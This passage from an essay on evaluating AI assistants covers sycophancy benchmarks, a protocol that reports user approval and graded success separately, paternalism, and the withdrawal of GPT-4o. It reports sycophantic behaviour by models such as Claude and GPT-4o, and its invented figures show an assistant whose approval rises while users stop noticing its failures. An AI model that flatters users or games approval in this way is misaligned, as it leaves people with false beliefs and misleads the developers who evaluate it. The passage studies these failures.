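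The answers can differ, since he might enjoy every conversation and still wish he had gone out more. If he reports high enjoyment but low endorsement, that would suggest the pattern seen in the companionship trials, where some people came to want an AI more while liking it less. If he enjoys the conversations, doesn't regret them and would choose them again after seeing how many hours he spent on them, that is much stronger evidence of success than a month of thumbs-ups.

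Developers have to keep surveying people after they stop using the assistant. Imagine 1,000 users, of whom 600 rate their conversations at 8 and 400 at 5, for an average of 6.8. Six weeks later, the 400 have left and the remaining 600 give ratings of 7.5. A survey of current users would show satisfaction rising from 6.8 to 7.5, even though nobody likes the assistant more.

Regret and endorsement are judgements too, and the wording of a question can influence them. "You spent 15 hours talking to a machine" invites regret more than "you had 30 conversations" does. Randomly varying the wording would show how much it matters. A developer can also offer the widower a weekly limit and see whether he accepts it, since accepting means giving something up and answering a survey doesn't. These checks would be excessive for a penguin joke, where an occasional question about the past month's jokes would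 be enough to catch an assistant that has started repeating itself.

### What a sycophancy score assumes

Many developers now report a separate sycophancy score, but to use it as a check on approval, evaluators still have to decide what success is first. Sycophancy is agreement or flattery beyond what the case warrants, so measuring it requires judging how much agreement or praise is warranted.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) make the assumption explicit in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. They count a response as sycophantic if the user has expressed a belief, preference or view of himself, the response moves towards it, and the move sacrifices accuracy, independent reasoning or a correction that the user needed. To check the last condition, they ask whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have said something materially different. A lawyer can answer that for the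 baker's clause, but advisers may differ on how to reply to someone's grief, and the score will then depend on which adviser the evaluator has in mind.

Different standards can reverse a ranking. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and compared two of the tests in them. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether a model drops an answer when a user objects. It ranked as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures behaviour such as validating people's feelings and accepting their framing of a personal problem. Both results can be correct because the tests measure different behaviour.

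The review sorts sycophancy by whether a model goes along with the user's position or flatters the user personally, and by whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. It also separates verifiable positions, such as factual claims, from subjective ones, such as opinions and values. A paper could fall into more than one category.

| What the model goes along with | Papers on open forms | Papers on subtle forms |
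|---|---|---|
| Verifiable positions | 44 | 11 |
| Subjective positions | 30 | 16 |
| The user's abilities or character | 12 | 1 |
| The user's emotions | 11 | 5 |

Most research covers tasks where success is easy to check. An answer key is enough to test whether a model abandons a correct answer to a sum, but there is none for how gently to criticise a poem. A low sycophancy score on the popular tests is therefore weak evidence that a model will avoid sycophancy when giving personal advice. Most tests are also short. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others.

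In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticise sycophancy research because none of the measures they reviewed recorded how people perceived the models' behaviour. A common method is to add a description of a user, such as a 38-year-old doctoral student, to the prompt and see whether the model's answer changes. But a change may be sensible personalisation, since a doctoral student and a child need different explanations. When researchers haven't asked people how they perceive the behaviour, Batzner and colleagues prefer a plainer term such as "agreeableness bias".

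They are right about flattery and tone, which people can judge for themselves. A user may see ordinary politeness in praise that an evaluator finds excessive. The objection is weaker when a model endorses a falsehood, because people often fail to recognise flattery, as the experiments on quarrels showed. If a false answer counted as sycophantic only when the user noticed, models whose flattery went undetected would get the best scores.

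### Agreement about taste

A test that counts agreeing with a user's tastes the same as agreeing with false claims can't distinguish a good assistant from a bad one. Suppose one user says he finds dry jokes funnier than puns, and another says that penguins live at the North Pole. An assistant that goes along with the first user has learned what will amuse him, but one that goes along with the second has left that user with a false belief. Given 100 statements of taste and 100 false claims, an assistant that follows every taste and corrects every falsehood agrees half the time, and so does one that argues with every taste and accepts every falsehood.

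The survey that accompanied the review seems to point the other way. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 kinds of behaviour, and they rated going along with subjective positions about as sycophantic as going along with verifiable ones. But the subjective examples included siding with the user in a personal conflict and reflecting a stance that conflicted with ethical judgement. Someone else may be wronged in such cases, so they aren't matters of taste. The experts also disagreed a good deal about individual behaviours, although 94% called sycophancy a significant problem.

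A fairer test would score three kinds of statement separately:

- For factual claims, the score should be accuracy. It should penalise giving in to a user who is wrong and also contradicting one who is right, since an assistant could otherwise do well by disagreeing with everybody.
- For tastes, agreement should cost nothing. The evaluator should check whether the assistant then delivers what the user likes.
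- For moral and political views, the evaluator can put the same question from users on opposite sides and compare the replies. The tone may differ, but both users should get the same important facts and objections.

The kind of task can change partway through a conversation. An assistant has no reason to argue with a man who likes his own poem, but if he then asks whether a magazine is likely to publish it, he wants a prediction, and an assistant that answers with praise may give him a wrong one.

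### Reporting two scores

An evaluation that combines approval and success in one number lets a gain in charm hide a loss in quality. The following protocol keeps them apart:

1. Before testing, divide each kind of request into dimensions, and decide which ones the user can settle and which need other evidence.
2. Have real users rate the answers before they learn how things turned out. For the dimensions they can settle, ask again weeks later.
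3. Have experts, hidden outcomes or software tests judge the same answers, without showing the graders the users' ratings.
4. Publish both scores, and the share of failed answers that users approved of.
5. Keep the tasks and graders the same for each version. If one has to change, mark some old answers again under the new arrangement.
6. Keep the success tests out of training, so that the assistant can't learn to pass them without doing the job.
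7. Decide before seeing the results how large a rise in the gap will delay a release.

The table shows invented results for three versions of an assistant, each tested on 1,000 requests where approval is only evidence of success. Users approve of 90% of each version's successful answers.

| Version | Approval | Success | Gap | Failed answers that users approved of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 81.0% | 70% | 11.0 points | 60% |
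| Second | 82.5% | 75% | 7.5 points | 60% |
| Third | 88.6% | 72% | 16.6 points | 85% |

The second version is a real improvement, and the gap narrows because there are fewer failures for users to miss. The third has clearly the highest approval, and its success rate is only slightly lower than the second's, so a developer who looked at either score alone might release it. But the gap has grown by 9.1 points since the second version, plus or minus about 4.4, and users now approve of most of the failures, so whatever changed has made bad answers harder for them to recognise.

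A widening gap between user approval and graded success is worth investigating, but it may be harmless. The assistant may have become more pleasant to deal with, or a new grader may be stricter. Reading the failed answers that users liked should help show which. A narrowing gap isn't always an improvement, because a rude assistant can lose approval without giving better answers.

For jokes and stories, the second score is how satisfied users say they are later, after reflection. If thumbs-ups rise while this score stays flat, the assistant has become better at getting thumbs-ups without making users more satisfied.

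## Who decides when the user and the standard disagree

Hidden outcomes and later surveys can show that a user is pleased with something that fails by another standard, but they don't determine what a developer should do if the user knows it fails and wants it anyway.

Suppose a retired teacher has written a novel and asks an assistant to read each chapter and say only nice things about it. He knows the book has faults, has no plans to publish it, and enjoys the attention. His daughter thinks he would be better off with honest criticism. They agree about how good the book is and how much he likes the praise, so no test of the assistant will show which of them is right.

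### The case for deferring to the user

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for that person's own good. John Stuart Mill gives the classic argument against it in *On Liberty* (1859). He argues that society may use force to stop people harming others, but that a person's own good isn't a sufficient reason to force him to do anything. Mill thinks adults usually know and care more about their own lives than outsiders do. On his view, a daughter may argue or plead with her father about a choice that affects only him, but the decision is his.

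A developer that won't supply flattery isn't forcing anyone to do anything, since the teacher can look for praise elsewhere. Mill's argument is stronger when a developer takes away something people already rely on and can't easily replace.

People who decide what is good for others have also made serious mistakes. In 1961, the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported that about 90% of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell cancer patients their diagnosis. In a similar American survey in 1979, 97% of doctors preferred to tell them. Treatment had improved in the meantime, but the earlier doctors had also been too confident that they knew how much truth a patient could bear. Their mistake was to put comfort ahead of candour, so distrust of experts isn't always a reason to prefer a more soothing assistant.

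A further problem is that developers have their own interests. A cautious assistant protects the company from lawsuits and bad publicity. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, warns that a model taught always to recommend professional help might learn to care more about "covering myself" than about the person it is talking to. But flattery can be profitable, so a developer that gives users whatever they like isn't disinterested either.

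### The case for limits

Mill allows an official to pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the official should warn him and let him choose. The bakery owner is like the man who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe. She wants a contract that works, so telling her about the bad clause helps her get one. The teacher has already been warned, so the choice is his.

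He may not stay so well informed, though. Praise is more enjoyable when it seems sincere, and after thirty chapters of it he may start to believe the book is good. If he then pays a company to print 2,000 copies, he is acting on a false belief that the assistant gave him, even though he asked for the praise.

Dependence is a different problem because the user's own wishes conflict. If the widower talks to his assistant every evening and wishes he didn't, a developer that wants to defer to him still has to choose which of his wishes to follow.

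A product can also create the wish it satisfies. In the month-long trial, relationship-seeking models increased people's interest in having an AI companion, so the models' popularity is a poor argument for making more of them. The wish may still be worth satisfying, like any acquired taste, but a developer has reason to ask whether users would mind how they acquired it.

Mill's principle protects choices that mainly concern the person who makes them. But a woman who wants to hear that a quarrel was all her sister's fault may treat her sister worse if an assistant agrees. An assistant that mentions the sister's side is protecting the sister, so it isn't being paternalistic, or at least not only paternalistic.

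### Declining to train on someone's approval

A developer can let the assistant give the teacher the praise he asked for without training it on his thumbs-up. Training on his approval is a separate decision that also affects people who never asked for praise.

Suppose 1,000 people each choose between a flattering and a candid review of their work. A hundred of them have asked for praise, and all of them choose the flattering review. Of the other 900, 468 choose the candid review and 432 choose the flattering one. In total, 532 people choose flattery and 468 choose candour. A developer who trained on the pooled choices would push the assistant towards flattery for everyone, even though most people who hadn't asked for praise preferred candour.

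Keeping the two groups apart solves this. The developer could train the assistant to give praise when someone asks for it, and use only the 900 other choices to set its default behavior. Nobody in either group loses an option. Leaving the teacher's approval out of training altogether would serve him slightly less well, because the assistant wouldn't learn which kinds of praise he likes, but it would intrude on him much less than refusing his request.

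### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that some users loved, with GPT-5, and most users could no longer choose the older model. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days. Protests spread within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and about 6% did both. One user said GPT-4o had "saved me from anxiety and depression", and another called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business".

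Many users objected to how OpenAI had made the decision. One compared the company to a "tyrant parent" who pulls away a child's plate and says the child doesn't know what it wants. The language of rights appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing a choice, compared with 14.9% of other posts, while the language of grief wasn't clearly more common in posts that mentioned losing a choice. Lai identified these themes by matching words and phrases, a rough method, but the pattern suggests that people resented being overruled as well as losing a companion.

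*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes how, after subscribers got the model back, OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to other models, whichever one the user had selected. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that this could happen in the middle of a chat. This overrode users more clearly than withdrawing the model had, since they had chosen one model and received another because of what they were talking about. The best defence is that people in acute distress may be in no state to choose. It doesn't cover people who are merely sad, and a system that looks for emotional topics will reroute many of them.

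OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It added that its newer models had better personalities and more settings, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure understates how many people cared, because only subscribers had regained access to the model in August. If one user in 20 subscribed and the 0.1% refers to all users, about 2% of subscribers were still choosing it daily. With hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people. But a company can't run every old model forever, and respecting people's choices doesn't require it to.

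OpenAI cited usage figures when it retired GPT-4o, although it could have cited users' wellbeing. In August, the company had admitted that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reported that the model featured in lawsuits over self-harm and delusions, and that no other OpenAI model scored higher for sycophancy. If these were the real reasons for retiring it, users had no chance to dispute them, because OpenAI hadn't presented them as reasons.

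The announcement also shows how a developer can override users and still be guided by their approval. The people most attached to GPT-4o lost it, but OpenAI said their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so their preferences also influenced how the newer models treated other users. Some of that influence took the form of optional settings, which affect only the people who choose them. A change to the models' default personality would affect everyone, so it is harder to justify by the wishes of a small group.

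### What attachment is evidence of

Researchers disagree about what the protests meant. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests they were grief over a lost attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". Wu collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts, from August 2025 to March 2026, and had GPT-4o mini classify them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count under two of these reasons.

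These reasons make it hard to dismiss the protest as grief alone. Grief may still play a part, since grieving people can have good reasons to complain and can also find respectable reasons for what they already feel. The posts come from people who joined a campaign, so they are weak evidence about the many users who switched models without comment.

Strong attachment is good evidence that losing the model will hurt. A developer should take that pain into account even if it thinks the attachment was a mistake, and it can reduce the pain by withdrawing the model carefully. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. One user in August wished for "a chance to say goodbye", which the notice in February at least allowed.

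Attachment is much weaker evidence that the model was good for someone. Two divorced men could be equally devoted to GPT-4o and write the same post about losing it, even if one had gained enough confidence from it to start seeing his friends again and the other had stopped answering his friends' calls. To tell them apart, someone would have to know how each man lived before, while and after he used the model.

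Some people see users' attachment to a model as a danger in itself. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) asks at what point so many users are attached to a model that regulators can no longer control its behaviour. But people also campaign to save libraries and television programmes, and few people take that as a sign that these are harmful. The worry is better founded if users became attached because they mistook a model's flattery for an honest opinion, since they might have been less attached had they known.

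### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they aim for

Both companies have published statements about users' well-being. OpenAI explained its aims in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), three days before it first removed GPT-4o. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives more detailed rules for the company's models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Users leave "having done what you came for" | People leave "feeling better off", and Claude serves their long-term interests |
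| Return visits | A sign that ChatGPT is useful | Welcome if they bring real value, but not if they come from compulsion |
| Flattery | Models should avoid it by default | Claude should avoid it out of concern for the user |
| A choice that seems unwise | Mention the concern briefly, then respect the decision | Voice concerns, but respect decisions within the user's "own life and purview" |

The two companies agree about most of this, and neither treats approval as the whole of success. Askell and colleagues come closest to a test for dependence when they write that acceptable forms of reliance are those a person "would endorse on reflection". By that test, the teacher's habit is acceptable if he thinks about it and is glad of it. The aim that people should feel better off is a less useful test, because flattery can have the same effect.

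OpenAI argues that its interests match its users', since people who get real help will keep subscribing. This argument often holds for coding help but is less convincing for companionship, where people can come to want more conversation while enjoying it less. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", but somebody at OpenAI still has to judge which time is beneficial.

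OpenAI also proposes a test for itself: "if someone we love turned to ChatGPT for support, would we feel reassured?" This test depends on how an onlooker would feel, so the daughter's unease would count against the teacher's praise. But when the company announced GPT-4o's retirement, it promised to treat "adults like adults", which would leave the decision to the teacher.

The *Model Spec* treats his request more precisely. It gives each rule a level of authority, and users can override the rule against sycophancy only by saying so explicitly. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone asks for an opinion on a haiku about a late-night fast-food meal. A good reply praises its details and mentions that it doesn't follow the usual syllable pattern, while a reply that only praises it breaks the rule. So the teacher will get some criticism unless he explicitly asks for none. Obviously enjoying praise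 doesn't count as asking, which keeps the assistant from drifting into flattery because he seems to like it.

But developers who build products on OpenAI's models can also override the rule. A company could turn on flattery in a companion app for users who never asked for it. Respect for users' choices can't justify that, because the company made the choice.

### Choosing candour in advance

In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens without steering his ship towards them, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be let go. Some psychiatric patients similarly specify, while they are well, how they want doctors to treat them in a crisis.

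Users could do the same with an assistant. The teacher might ask for only praise on his chapters, but a frank opinion as soon as he mentions publishing or spending money. He would be setting his own standard when he isn't anxious about a particular chapter. If he later gave a frank answer a thumbs-up, the developer would also have good evidence that the assistant got the manner right, because he had asked for frankness.

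ChatGPT's settings for warmth and enthusiasm give users only partial control over its replies. They affect how a reply sounds, and a warm reply can still be frank. A useful setting would let users choose how it responds in particular situations, such as whether it should tell them unprompted that a plan is likely to fail.

Most people never open such settings, so the developer decides for them by choosing the default. Asking everyone at the start would help, but new users don't yet know what months of an assistant's praise or company will be like. After six months they do know, but by then the assistant may have changed what they want. Asking at both points and showing people their earlier answer would at least let them see any change.

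The earlier choice isn't always the wiser one. The widower might ask for complete frankness in January and want only kindness on the anniversary of his wife's death. Holding him to the January setting would be cruel. But a setting that any request can cancel immediately won't restrain anybody. OpenAI leans towards following the present request. In one example, a frustrated user says he doesn't want to hear both sides, and the assistant agrees to stop presenting them for the rest of the conversation.

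A reasonable arrangement would let users change the tone immediately but make them wait a day before turning off warnings about money or health that they had asked for. Even a frank setting can't protect people from what they don't know. The man with back pain may choose gentle replies without knowing that numbness is an emergency, so the assistant should tell him under any setting, unless he already knows and has said he doesn't want to hear it again.

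Some people can't make the choice. Children are the simplest case, and OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) adds separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. Adults who are losing touch with reality are harder to recognise. While he is well, a man might tell his assistant to always take his side. If he later comes to believe that his neighbours are poisoning him, following that instruction would strengthen the delusion and could endanger the neighbours, who never agreed to it.
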